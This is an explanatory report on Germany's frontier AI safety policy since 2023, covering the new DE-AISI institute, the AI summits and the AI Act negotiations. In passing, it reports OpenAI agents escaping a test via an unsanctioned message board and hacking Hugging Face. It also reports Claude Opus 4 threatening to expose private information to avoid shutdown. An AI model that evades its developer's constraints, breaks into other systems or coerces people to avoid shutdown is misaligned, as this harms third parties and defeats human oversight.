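# Germany and frontier AI safety since the Bletchley summit

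## What is frontier AI safety, and who deals with it in Germany?

Frontier AI safety is the work of understanding and limiting the severe harm that frontier models could cause. These are the most capable general AI models at a given time, so the group changes as the technology advances, and models that belonged to it in 2023 no longer do. Britain used the same kind of relative definition when it founded the first state body in this field. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defined the new institute's subject as the most advanced AI capabilities of the day and whatever came after them.

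The AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, uses terms other than "frontier AI". It has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks and which companies can build into many products. Most of these are not frontier models. For the most capable ones, the Act adds the notion of systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that they could cause across the EU.

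Some dangerous models fall outside both terms. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) give the example of genome language models, specialised systems that could make it easier to design a dangerous pathogen. They want a national institute to monitor such models too, but concede that interpreting "frontier" broadly could overstretch the institute.

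### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. Governments worry most about cyberattacks and the development of biological or chemical weapons. In its 2023 paper, the UK government asked whether a model could "meaningfully lower barriers for a human attacker". That depends on whether someone who would have failed without the model could succeed with it, more than on whether the model can state facts about chemistry.

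By spring 2026, British ministers believed that AI was already reducing the expertise needed for serious cyberattacks. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that the most serious attacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, but that new models were becoming able to do work that once required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses. In Germany, the subject reached a wider public through Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, attributes that attention to a debate over whether attackers could use Mythos against the country's financial system. Outsiders can check less of the evidence on biological and chemical weapons because the tests require sensitive knowledge. The UK government used this to argue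 for a state institute, saying that only governments can run evaluations that touch on national security.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, which can happen even without a malicious user. According to the same British paper, the abilities that would make this possible include deceiving human operators, replicating without human help and adapting when people try to intervene. The paper also raised the possibility that people could use AI systems to create more powerful ones, which could bring rapid advances.

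The likelihood of any of this was disputed in 2023, as Michelle Donelan, the British minister responsible, acknowledged in her foreword. At least one relevant incident has happened since. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee of the British parliament, described the episode in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the minister for AI. She did not suggest that OpenAI had been unable to stop the agents, so the case does not meet the full definition. It does show AI systems evading constraints set by their developer, which was mostly a hypothesis in 2023.

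### One German word for two English ones

German has a single word, *Sicherheit*, for both "safety" and "security". The headline of dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) therefore doesn't make clear which of the two Germany's new institute is for. In English, security usually means protection against deliberate attacks, and safety means protection against harm from the system itself or from accidents with it.

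Countries draw the line between AI safety and AI security differently. A report by the news agency dpa, published by Newswav as *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*, explained AI security as protection against cyberattacks and AI safety as making sure that models do not become dangerous for humanity. The British use "security" more broadly. When the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, he counted chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as security matters. His statement, in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), left questions of bias and freedom of speech to other parts of his department. He also allowed for loss of control, noting that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users.

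A model that helps a terrorist grow a pathogen is therefore a security problem in London, but under dpa's division it would seem to be a safety problem. The distinction matters in Germany because different agencies now handle safety and security. Pralle and colleagues report that in the new institute, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the national cybersecurity agency, covers "security" and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA) covers "safety". The institute's English name is the German AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI).

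### The British institute as a model

An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced models and advises government. Britain's institute, UK AISI, largely inspired the German plans. It grew out of a 2023 meeting at Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled the three men warning that the technology was advancing ever faster and would deeply affect the state, jobs and national security. He announced the institute in November 2023 at the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park.

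The founding paper gave the institute three jobs: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. Evaluation is the main one. A developer grants pre-deployment access, which is permission for an outside body to test a model before its release. The institute's staff then measure what the model can do, such as how much it could help with a cyberattack, and try to break through its safeguards. This work went to a public body because most such tests took place inside the companies, where nobody else could verify the results.

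The UK government acknowledged that evaluators may underestimate a model's capabilities and that a test cannot prove safeguards will hold. UK AISI therefore does not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release a model, and it is not a regulator.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that no law obliges companies to share their models with the British institute. They nonetheless judge it highly effective and credit its pre-release tests with uncovering dozens of vulnerabilities. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, argues in *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* that developers give the British institute access to unreleased models because they benefit from its expertise. Bitkom's members include nearly all the large global technology firms, so it has an interest in keeping such arrangements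 voluntary, but its explanation fits the British experience up to the autumn of 2026.

The arrangement broke down temporarily in September 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on 22 September, and the White House had reportedly asked both companies not to share them with UK AISI until American authorities had finished their own tests. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reports that a senior US official justified this by saying that the companies were American and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. UK AISI regained access after 17 days. A country that copies the British model therefore depends on the developers' goodwill and, if they are American, on the US government as well.

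Britain's AI Security Institute is large for a body of its kind. In mid-2026 it reported funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. Bitkom counted more than 250 employees in total and converted the annual budget to more than €76 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for the institute in October 2026. The institute developed within the science ministry, but by November 2026 the government's page on it placed it in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government.

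### Who is responsible in Germany

The Chancellery, two ministries and two agencies share the work on frontier AI in Germany, with no single authority in charge. Since 2025, a National Security Council has coordinated security policy above these bodies.

The council sits in the Chancellery, the head of government's office, and the Chancellor chairs it. It is based on the coalition agreement of 9 April 2025, which Bitkom's *Aufstellung des Nationalen Sicherheitsrats* (2025) quotes. In that agreement, the Christian Democrats (CDU and CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) agreed to develop the older Federal Security Council into a body that would coordinate the main questions of security policy, work on strategy and foresight, and produce a common assessment of the situation. The council must respect the *Ressortprinzip*, the constitutional rule that ministers run their own ministries independently,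 so it can bring ministries to a shared decision but does not replace them. On 8 June 2026 it approved the creation of DE-AISI. *Germany to set up AI safety institute* (dpa) reports that the institute is to pool German expertise on what advanced systems can do and how dangerous they could become.

The Federal Ministry for Digital Affairs and State Modernisation (BMDS) leads on AI legislation. It steered the KI-MIG, which assigns national supervision under the AI Act, through parliament. Its public statements have promoted AI as much as they have urged caution. In a Bundestag speech in March 2026, the ministry warned that if Germany regulated away every risk from the outset, others would set the standards (Bundesregierung, *zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI*, 2026). The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, responded to the OpenAI incident of July 2026 by calling for Germany to reduce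 its dependence on foreign AI more quickly (Asharq Al-Awsat, *German Minister Urges Faster AI Self-Sufficiency After OpenAI Test Breach*).

The Federal Ministry of the Interior approaches AI through cyber defence. In June, Dobrindt (2026) presented a bill that would move the authorities from observing attacks to actively repelling them (*Rede des Bundesministers des Innern, Alexander Dobrindt, zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit*). The interior and digital ministries set up DE-AISI together, according to Invest in Berlin, the capital's business promotion site.

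The BSI falls under the interior ministry. *Germany is reinforcing its digital defences* (Zinn, 2026) describes it as the authority that handles the technical side of cybersecurity and issues warnings, minimum standards and recommendations. It has its own enforcement powers in information security, and until the summer of 2026 it also led the government's work on AI security.

The BNetzA began as a regulator of networks such as telecommunications and energy, and the KI-MIG made it the central authority for the AI Act in Germany. In July, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) described its tasks as coordinating the other authorities and supervising AI in product sectors that previously had no supervisor. The financial regulator BaFin still supervises banks and insurers, and the media authorities of the federal states still supervise the media. In *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt*, Bitkom welcomed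 the choice of a central body but warned of a patchwork if the 16 states do not take a common approach.

Little of this supervision covers frontier models. The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, oversees the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models, while each member state remains responsible for its own national security. Pralle and colleagues base their case for a German institute alongside the European one on this division.

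### What changed in May 2025

Friedrich Merz of the CDU replaced the Social Democrat Olaf Scholz as Chancellor in May 2025. Under Scholz, one ministry handled both digital policy and transport, and the economics and justice ministries shared the lead on the AI Act. Merz created a separate digital ministry, the BMDS, and made it responsible for the national law implementing the AI Act. His government set up the National Security Council that summer.

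The new structure did not produce quick results. EU law required every member state to name its supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025, as the government acknowledged in its KI-MIG bill, but the Bundestag was still debating that bill in March 2026. The decision on DE-AISI came 13 months after the change of government. Merz did provide a ministry with AI as a main task and a forum where the Chancellery, the interior ministry and the digital ministry could settle a question that concerned all three.

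### Timeline, November 2023 to the end of 2026

- **November 2023:** The UK hosts the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and announces UK AISI.
- **May 2024:** Germany endorses the Seoul Statement of Intent, which supports AI safety institutes and their cooperation.
- **1 August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force.
- **February 2025:** France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris, and the UK renames its institute.
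- **9 April 2025:** The CDU, CSU and SPD agree to create a National Security Council.
- **May 2025:** Merz succeeds Scholz, and the BMDS begins work.
- **2 August 2025:** The EU deadline for naming national authorities passes without a German law.
- **27 August 2025:** The federal cabinet deals with the new council, a date from the Wikipedia article *National Security Council (Germany)*.
- **February 2026:** India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
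- **First half of 2026:** Anthropic delays the release of Claude Mythos, and the German government at first has no access.
- **8 June 2026:** The National Security Council decides to establish DE-AISI.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI agents escape the limits of a test and hack Hugging Face.
- **29 July 2026:** The BNetzA presents its central role under the AI Act.
- **31 August 2026:** The federal government announces the first phase of DE-AISI in Berlin.
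- **September to October 2026:** UK AISI loses early access to new American models for 17 days.
- **24 October 2026:** The British government announces a further £120 million for UK AISI.

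## What did Germany do and sign at the AI summits?

Germany has taken part in the AI summits since the first, at Bletchley Park, and signed the main declarations of the first three, none of which is legally binding. The most important for German policy has been the Seoul Statement of Intent on AI safety institutes, which Germany endorsed in May 2024, two years before it decided to found one. German ministers were uneasy from the beginning about a summit devoted mainly to the dangers of AI, and worked to get its benefits onto the agenda.

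### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Two weeks after the summit, the government reported on it to the German parliament's digital committee. The minutes, *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (Bundestag, 2023), give a fairly frank account of what Germany had wanted and what it got.

On the first day, digital ministers from 28 states met with people from companies, research and civil society. On the second day, heads of government or their deputies met in a smaller group, while the digital ministers held a separate session. Volker Wissing, then minister for digital affairs and transport, represented Germany, and Benjamin Brake, who ran the ministry's digital policy department, stood in for him on the second day. Robert Habeck, the vice-chancellor and economics minister, attended the leaders' meeting in place of Chancellor Olaf Scholz.

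Before the summit began, the participating states had agreed on the Bletchley Declaration, which addresses how to identify and contain the risks of especially capable AI systems. The EU collected its member states' positions and negotiated the wording with countries outside Europe, so Germany did not negotiate with them directly. When a Green member of the committee asked how the talks with China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil had gone, the government could say only that the EU had conducted them. Maximilian Mordhorst of the liberal FDP, a governing party at the time, called the result a minimal consensus. The declaration is indeed limited to general principles. According to the chair's statement published by the UK government, it holds that no single part of society can deal with the effects of frontier AI alone, a principle that assigns no task to any particular government.

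Daniela Kluckert, a junior minister in Wissing's department, told the committee that Germany had wanted regulation without an international race to regulate, and had wanted the opportunities of AI kept in view. Brake said the ministry had pushed hard before the summit for attention to opportunities. It obtained a ministers' session on them, where the Germans talked mostly about health care. Habeck made a similar argument among the leaders and asked that their summary mention opportunities at the start. Anna Christmann, the economics ministry's commissioner for the digital economy, called this a clear position of the whole government. Brake conceded that the summit had still been mainly about risks, some of them well in the future.

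The German delegation took those risks seriously. Vice-Chancellor Habeck raised the problem of open-source AI, which anyone can inspect and modify. Daniela Brönstrup, the official who accompanied him, called it a double-edged sword because its openness can also give attackers a way in. The scientists present disagreed sharply about this, and the summit did not settle the question. Some civil society groups had complained that the declaration focused on distant harms and neglected present ones. Christmann partly agreed, saying that frontier AI deserved the attention but that the international talks should also cover the effects of existing models.

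Barbara Benkstein of the far-right AfD then asked what the government knew about the safety institutes planned in Britain and the United States, and whether Germany intended to create a similar one. Kluckert replied that the government had no information about them and planned nothing similar. Rishi Sunak had announced UK AISI in connection with a summit that two German ministers had just attended. The government was focused on the AI Act, then in its final negotiations. Christmann told the committee that the Act already put the EU ahead on the kind of framework expected of states at the summit.

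Germany had no concrete plan to host a summit either, although Kluckert could imagine one and praised the country as a place to hold conferences. Brake had found the side conversations especially valuable, above all those about a code of conduct for AI developers. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, had published the code shortly before.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak led a video meeting of leaders on 21 May, and the ministers met the next day. The hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting.

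Germany supported all three texts that came out of the Seoul summit. The leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration, with the Statement of Intent as an annex. The ministers adopted the longer *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*. The version published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2024) lists a representative of the EU and ministers from 27 countries, including Germany but not China.

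In the fourth paragraph of the Declaration (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024), the signatories "support existing and ongoing efforts" by participants to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". They also promise to strive for cooperation on safety research by "nurturing networks between these organizations". The wording leaves governments a lot of discretion, because it refers to efforts they are already making and a country without an institute could point to a research programme or a regulator instead.

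The annex is more specific about the science and no stricter about the institutes. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU "commend the collective work to create or expand public and/or government-backed institutions" that do research and testing or develop guidance on AI safety. They then state a shared intent to make their technical methods compatible. The steps they "may" take include:

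- sharing information about what models can do and where their limits and risks lie,
- monitoring harms and safety incidents,
- exchanging evaluations and data sets or building them jointly,
- setting up common technical resources.

Even then, information sharing applies only "as appropriate" and work on evaluations and data sets only "where appropriate". The last paragraph announces a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners".

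The Council of the EU's *Bericht an den Rat und Ersuchen* (2024), a note preparing the EU's own approval, reports that the European Commission classified all three texts as non-binding instruments. According to the same note, the hosts said only at a late stage that they wanted signatures, which left little time. The Commission showed drafts to the member states on 8 May, asked for written comments and submitted revised versions on 13 May, eight days before the summit. Germany could therefore influence the wording as an EU member as well as sign in its own name.

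The Statement of Intent did not oblige Germany to found an institute. The words "commend" and "support" do not require a signatory to build anything, and the text sets no deadline. Pralle and colleagues describe the decision of June 2026 as implementing a German commitment under the Statement, and they note that it came more than two years later. That is reasonable as a political judgement, because a country that wants a network of institutes can be expected to contribute one, but it goes too far if it means an obligation. The German government also read the Seoul texts loosely when members of parliament asked about international cooperation in July 2025. In its answer, the Bundestag's *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (2025), the government said that the planned cooperation also covered research programmes and supervisory authorities. It called the summit declarations legally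 non-binding, but added that such texts can find their way into law, as the OECD's definition of AI did in the AI Act.

Other signatories had moved faster than Germany. The Atlantic Council pointed out that Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore had set up AI safety institutes between the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and that by Seoul the EU had an AI Office with a unit dedicated to safety.

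### The network of institutes

The network announced in Seoul launched later in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. All of them except Kenya had signed the Statement of Intent. Germany and Italy are the only signatories that are not members in their own right.

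France takes part through INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, even though the EU has its own seat. The EU's seat would not have stopped Germany from doing the same. It represents Germany only indirectly, since the AI Office belongs to the Commission and does not take instructions from Berlin.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members presented this as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The new name dropped the word "safety", but the work remained close to what the Statement of Intent had described.

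An example is the network's first guidance on best practice, which it completed in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises it. The guidance covers how to define a test's purpose, choose benchmarks and make results comparable between institutes. It also covers capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. Testers who do this badly can mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one.

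Individual members published papers alongside the guidance. INESIA advised evaluators with limited time, computing power and access to models to establish first which decision a test will inform and whether any result would change it, and to begin with light tests that show whether a closer look is worthwhile. The Canadian institute argued for openness about methods, except for sensitive material such as data on biological or chemical hazards and techniques for breaking safeguards. A new institute in Berlin will also have to decide how to use limited resources and how much to publish. Germany had no institute among the members when they worked on these questions.

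Germany was still not listed as a member of the network in July 2026, about six weeks after the National Security Council had decided to found DE-AISI, but it was already building ties with individual members. That month, the French and German cabinets agreed at a joint meeting that DE-AISI and INESIA would work together, as reported in Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security* (2026). Pralle and colleagues conclude from joint statements with France and Britain that Germany intends DE-AISI to join the network. They also cite a digital ministry spokesperson who said in early August that exchanges with the French and British institutes and with the AI Office had begun. Wählisch notes that the institute's official tasks include working on common standards with international partners, and the network is the obvious place to do so. Germany will have missed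 the first guidance document, but the members planned to work next on evaluating AI agents, where much less is settled.

### The International AI Safety Report

Germany's most continuous contribution to the summit process has been an adviser to what is now called the International AI Safety Report. The states at Bletchley agreed to support this scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in charge of the writing group and an Expert Advisory Panel of representatives from the participating countries to advise it. By mid-November 2023 the German government had nominated Antonio Krüger, the head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), to the panel. An interim version of the report came out for the Seoul summit, and Krüger was still on the panel when the 2026 edition appeared.

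In Seoul, Germany and the other signatories of the Statement of Intent said they would use assessments like this one to "guide and align" their policies where appropriate. In a July 2025 answer to parliament, the German government said it drew on various sources, including the International AI Safety Report, to learn about the abilities and risks of general-purpose models. The AfD had asked whether the government had information about tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that had been reported in the press. In one test, the model had threatened to reveal private information about a fictional employee to avoid being shut down, and according to the question it did so in 84 percent of the scenarios. The government said it had no further information.

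The report is of little use in such a case. It summarises published research across the field and does not test individual models, and the edition then available had come out in January 2025, months before Opus 4. German officials could learn from it what kinds of behaviour worried researchers, but they depended on the developer or a foreign institute to find out what a particular new model did.

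Krüger drew a similar conclusion when the next edition appeared in February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit. In DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026), Krüger said that other major AI nations were a step ahead and that Germany needed its own AI safety institute to follow the technology and continuously advise the government. Krüger also asked for more investment in AI research, from which DFKI would benefit. Still, Krüger was the government's own nominee to the panel and was calling for the kind of body that Kluckert had ruled out in 2023.

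The 2026 edition gave that call some support. It found that AI agents were acting more independently, which leaves people less control over them, and that criminals were using AI more in cyberattacks, though not yet in fully autonomous ones. The number of companies with a voluntary plan for managing frontier risks had doubled within a year. Technical safeguards had improved but remained vulnerable.

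### Paris, New Delhi and the turn to competitiveness

France organised the third summit, the AI Action Summit of February 2025, together with India. This time Scholz went in person. The final statement, "Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", is non-binding, like the Seoul texts. Its opening, in the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists the public interest, the digital divide between countries and the UN's development goals as priorities. The Council of the EU's *Schriftliches Verfahren zur Billigung der Erklärung* (2025), dated 6 February, gave the member states until noon the next day to approve or reject the EU's endorsement.

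Germany also signed the statement in its own name. The United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance used the summit to warn against excessive regulation of AI. The British government objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security. Germany's signature is hard to count as a sign of greater concern about frontier risks, because Britain, the country with the most developed safety institute, refused partly over security.

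Official German accounts of the Paris summit say little about dangerous capabilities. The German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *AI meets public administration* (2025) reports that the leaders discussed both the potential and the risks of AI, and singles out the need for European solutions and a plan by more than 60 businesses to invest €150 billion in European AI. Much of the rest describes a hackathon where officials worked on a tool that checks documents for personal or sensitive data before release. *AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), on the German development ministry's BMZ Digital.Global website, says the summit concentrated on the opportunities of AI and on how Europe could best position itself against its competitors. DFKI's *AI Action Summit*, in which four researchers, including Krüger, commented on the results, similarly welcomed €200 billion of planned investment and the prospect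 of European standards for trustworthy AI. The ministries wrote their pages to promote their own work, so the pages show what the government wanted the public to notice but are a poor guide to what Scholz said in private.

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. Only the first of the four had "safety" in its title.

Germany seems to have favoured competitiveness from the start of the summit series, rather than moving to it from safety as the series did. The minutes from November 2023 show Wissing and Habeck already asking for more about opportunities when the summit was still about catastrophic risk, and the government had no plans for an institute. By Paris the series had moved towards the German position. Seoul is the main exception, though the text Germany signed there let each country decide how much to do. The change of government in May 2025 does not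 seem to have altered this preference much, judging by the digital ministry's warnings against overregulation.

In 2026, Germany began to build its own capacity to judge the risks, working outside the summits through the National Security Council and agreements with individual partners, but it continued to emphasize competitiveness. In September 2026, after leading AI developers had called for a slowdown, a spokesperson for the digital ministry said that a halt was not a viable option for Europe, whose digital sovereignty depended on further development. In the same statement, reported in Anadolu Ajansı's *Almanya yapay zeka denetimine ABD ve Çin'in katılmasını istedi*, the spokesperson said that the government took the developers' warnings seriously. The ministry said models that break out of a test environment and get into other systems on their own would be a completely new kind of threat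 and would require new policy.

The ministry added that effective international oversight had to include the United States and China, and that Germany would raise the matter in the G7, a forum German officials had already favoured in 2023. China is not a G7 member, but it attended the Bletchley Park summit and signed the declaration there.

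## What did Germany want EU law to require of the most capable models?

In the autumn of 2023, Germany wanted the EU's AI Act to leave the most capable models largely to self-regulation. Together with France and Italy, it proposed codes of conduct, a compulsory information sheet for each model and no penalties at first. The European Parliament wanted binding duties, and the final law includes them, with stricter ones for the models that could do the most harm. Germany approved the law in February 2024 after a dispute inside the coalition. The changes Chancellor Merz has since called for concern AI in industry.

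### The joint paper of November 2023

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its draft sorted AI systems by what people use them for, with strict rules for risky uses and few for the rest. A model that can write code, summarise medical records and draft letters does not fit easily into this scheme. In 2023, negotiators called such models "foundation models", a term the final law replaced with "general-purpose AI models".

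In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted a position that added an article, 28b, to the law. It would have required every developer of a foundation model to manage risks, check its training data, disclose AI-generated content and list the copyrighted works it had used. By November, Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council of member states, were discussing a tiered plan. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023) describes the plan as setting stricter rules for developers of "high-impact" models, including outside audits after release and red-teaming before it, in which testers try to get around a model's safeguards. Germany, France and Italy rejected the plan, and the talks stalled on 10 November. Agence Europe called the three countries' position a U-turn.

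Their alternative is set out in the Governments of Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), an informal negotiating document of two pages. It became public through Reuters on 18 November, about two weeks after the Bletchley summit, in a report by Rinke, in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*. The governments called their plan "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". It would have worked as follows:

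1. Every developer of a foundation model publishes a model card, a document explaining how the model works, what it can do and where its limits lie. This is the compulsory part.
2. Developers follow codes of conduct, which could draw on the principles that the G7 had just agreed.
3. An AI governance body could help to write guidelines and could check the model cards.
4. Companies that notice a developer breaking the code can report it to this body, which makes suspected violations public.
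5. Nobody pays a penalty at first. After an observation period, the EU could introduce sanctions if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency rules without correcting themselves, and only after a further impact assessment.

The governments took their examples of what a model card should include from existing industry practice: the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming. Developers would therefore have had a large say in what they disclosed. A company whose tests showed that its model could help build a weapon would have had to describe the model's capabilities, but the plan did not oblige it to reduce the danger or delay the release.

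Bareis, a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, wrote that the plan had no external check and no way of imposing sanctions. That is slightly unfair, since the governments allowed for both. But they wrote only that the body "could" check the cards and that sanctions "could" follow, so a developer had little to fear for the first few years.

The paper is hard to reconcile with the government's assurance to the Bundestag, in the same month, that the AI Act had put the EU ahead. In Brussels, Germany was trying to remove most of the binding rules for the strongest models from that Act. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, also pointed out that governments had just met at Bletchley to discuss the serious risks of the next foundation models, yet three of them now wanted to exempt such models and regulate their applications instead.

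### Why Berlin wanted to regulate uses

Germany had stated its position before the joint paper. On 25 October, a week before Bletchley, the government answered questions from the AfD in *Vorschlag des Europäischen Parlaments zum Verordnungsvorschlag der Europäischen Kommission*. It said that the Act was a product safety law and should apply primarily to uses of AI, because the risks of a general model only materialise in use. It also said that requirements for the models themselves had to be foreseeable, proportionate and achievable.

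The government listed errors, hate speech, disinformation, manipulation and discrimination as risks. It did not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. When asked about the call for a research moratorium that many scientists had signed in March, it replied that the discussion seemed to have died down. Regulating uses is a reasonable approach to the harms the government listed, because an authority can find and fine, for example, an employer that rejects applicants with a biased system. But a criminal who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen will not comply with rules for users, so any safeguard has to come from the company that built the model or offers it.

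Jonas Andrulis, the founder of the Heidelberg company Aleph Alpha, argued the developers' side at a Bundestag hearing in May 2023 (*Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung*, 2023). He compared parts of the draft EU law to holding computer manufacturers responsible for the nasty letters people write on their machines. He said that Aleph Alpha could neither predict nor control what its customers did with its models, and that every new requirement took up creative energy its leading thinkers could have put into new business models.

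Business associations made similar arguments. Bitkom's statement of 23 November, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), called the tiered plan a mistake because a model's size did not indicate its risk, and warned that Europe would drive AI companies and experts abroad. In June, executives from about 150 European companies had signed *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), an open letter claiming that Parliament's text would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. According to heise online's *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm*, Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's negotiators, replied that the draft required only transparency.

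The Decoder reported that the code was originally meant to bind only the major providers, most of them American. The three governments feared that this would hurt European start-ups rather than help them, because customers might have less trust in smaller providers that were not bound by any rules. They therefore wanted the same light rules for everyone.

The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 mostly small AI companies, supported the three governments but pointed to a weakness in their plan. Many of its members might build products on other companies' models. If a hospital buys such a product, the small firm that sells it has to meet the safety rules and may be liable for mistakes, although it knows little about the underlying model. The association therefore asked for a clearly defined list of minimum requirements for model developers. It rejected the tiers and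 a threshold based on computing power, but wanted something firmer than a voluntary code.

### Aleph Alpha's access to the government

Aleph Alpha had the most obvious interest in the outcome of any German company, and it had unusually good access to the government. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 12 meetings between the company and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. Olaf Scholz, Robert Habeck and Volker Wissing all took part in such meetings. In August, Andrulis met the whole cabinet as a guest at its retreat in Meseberg.

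The German group LobbyControl obtained papers in which Aleph Alpha insisted that the EU should regulate only applications of AI, not the models. The government took the same view. LobbyControl also cites an internal memo from April 2023 in which the economics ministry recommended making itself "visible" on AI because of the wide media coverage. In October, officials from Germany, France and Italy met technology companies to discuss industrial cooperation, and Habeck afterwards called for innovation-friendly rules that would include general-purpose AI.

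In France, the main lobbyist for the start-up Mistral AI was Cédric O, a former digital minister. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Aleph Alpha and Mistral "tipped the scales" with their governments. The meetings and papers show that Aleph Alpha had the opportunity to make its argument and did so, but not that it changed anyone's mind. Bitkom and others were saying the same, and a government that wanted German AI companies to succeed may have needed little persuading. The more serious problem is that ministers heard so much from a company that would have to obey the rules. Independent researchers, many of whom disagreed with the company, had no comparable series of meetings on record.

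### The researchers' objections

On 28 November, an international group of scientists wrote to the German government. According to Bareis, they warned that the Act "would be regarded as a historic failure" if it no longer covered foundation models. The Dutch magazine Computable names Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the scientists. Weeks earlier, Germany and the other states at Bletchley had backed Bengio to lead their scientific report on AI risks.

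The scientists argued that only the developer knows the training data, the design of the safeguards and the likely weak points. If the developer leaves a dangerous flaw in place, nobody further down the chain can fully fix it. They also rejected the claim that exempting the models would help innovation, because small companies would then bear the liability and compliance costs for a model they could not inspect.

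Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, used a simpler comparison at a press briefing on 7 December, transcribed in Science Media Center Germany's *AI Act* (2023). If lead is getting into a mountain spring, she said, it makes little sense to force every household to install a filter and leave the spring alone. She also said that if a model has too many uses for its maker to foresee the risks, as the industry mainly argued, that is a reason to treat it as a high-risk technology.

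Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder), objected to self-regulation because a company can leave a voluntary scheme whenever it likes, as Elon Musk had done with Twitter. Of the critics, he spoke most directly about the dangers discussed at Bletchley. He wanted all foundation models, including those below the top level, to have compulsory safeguards against their use for malware, bioterrorism and chemical weapons.

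Hacker cited a new study by The Future Society, a think tank, which estimated that developing a high-end model cost around €60 million and that complying with rules like Parliament's would cost about one percent of that, or some €600,000. He had made the best counterargument himself at the Bundestag hearing in May, when he warned that some compliance costs are fixed, so that Google and Microsoft could absorb them easily and small European firms could not. He also wanted rules for models to be the exception then, and most risk management to take place where companies use them. By December, he believed that Aleph Alpha and Mistral could afford the duties under discussion, because these largely matched what good developers did anyway.

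Some researchers worried about binding rules for a different reason. In LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, supporters of open-source AI argued that requirements for foundation models could stifle open research, which they considered necessary to make large models safe.

Outside access was another point of disagreement. Hacker and Wachter wanted vetted researchers to have a right to examine the models, similar to the one in the EU's law on large online platforms. Wachter compared red-teaming through a normal user interface to judging whether a house is dangerous by questioning the doorman. The German government had rejected such a requirement in October, saying that research on generative AI was possible without it. Two and a half years later, the government was trying to get access to a model that its developer had held back.

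### The compromise of December 2023

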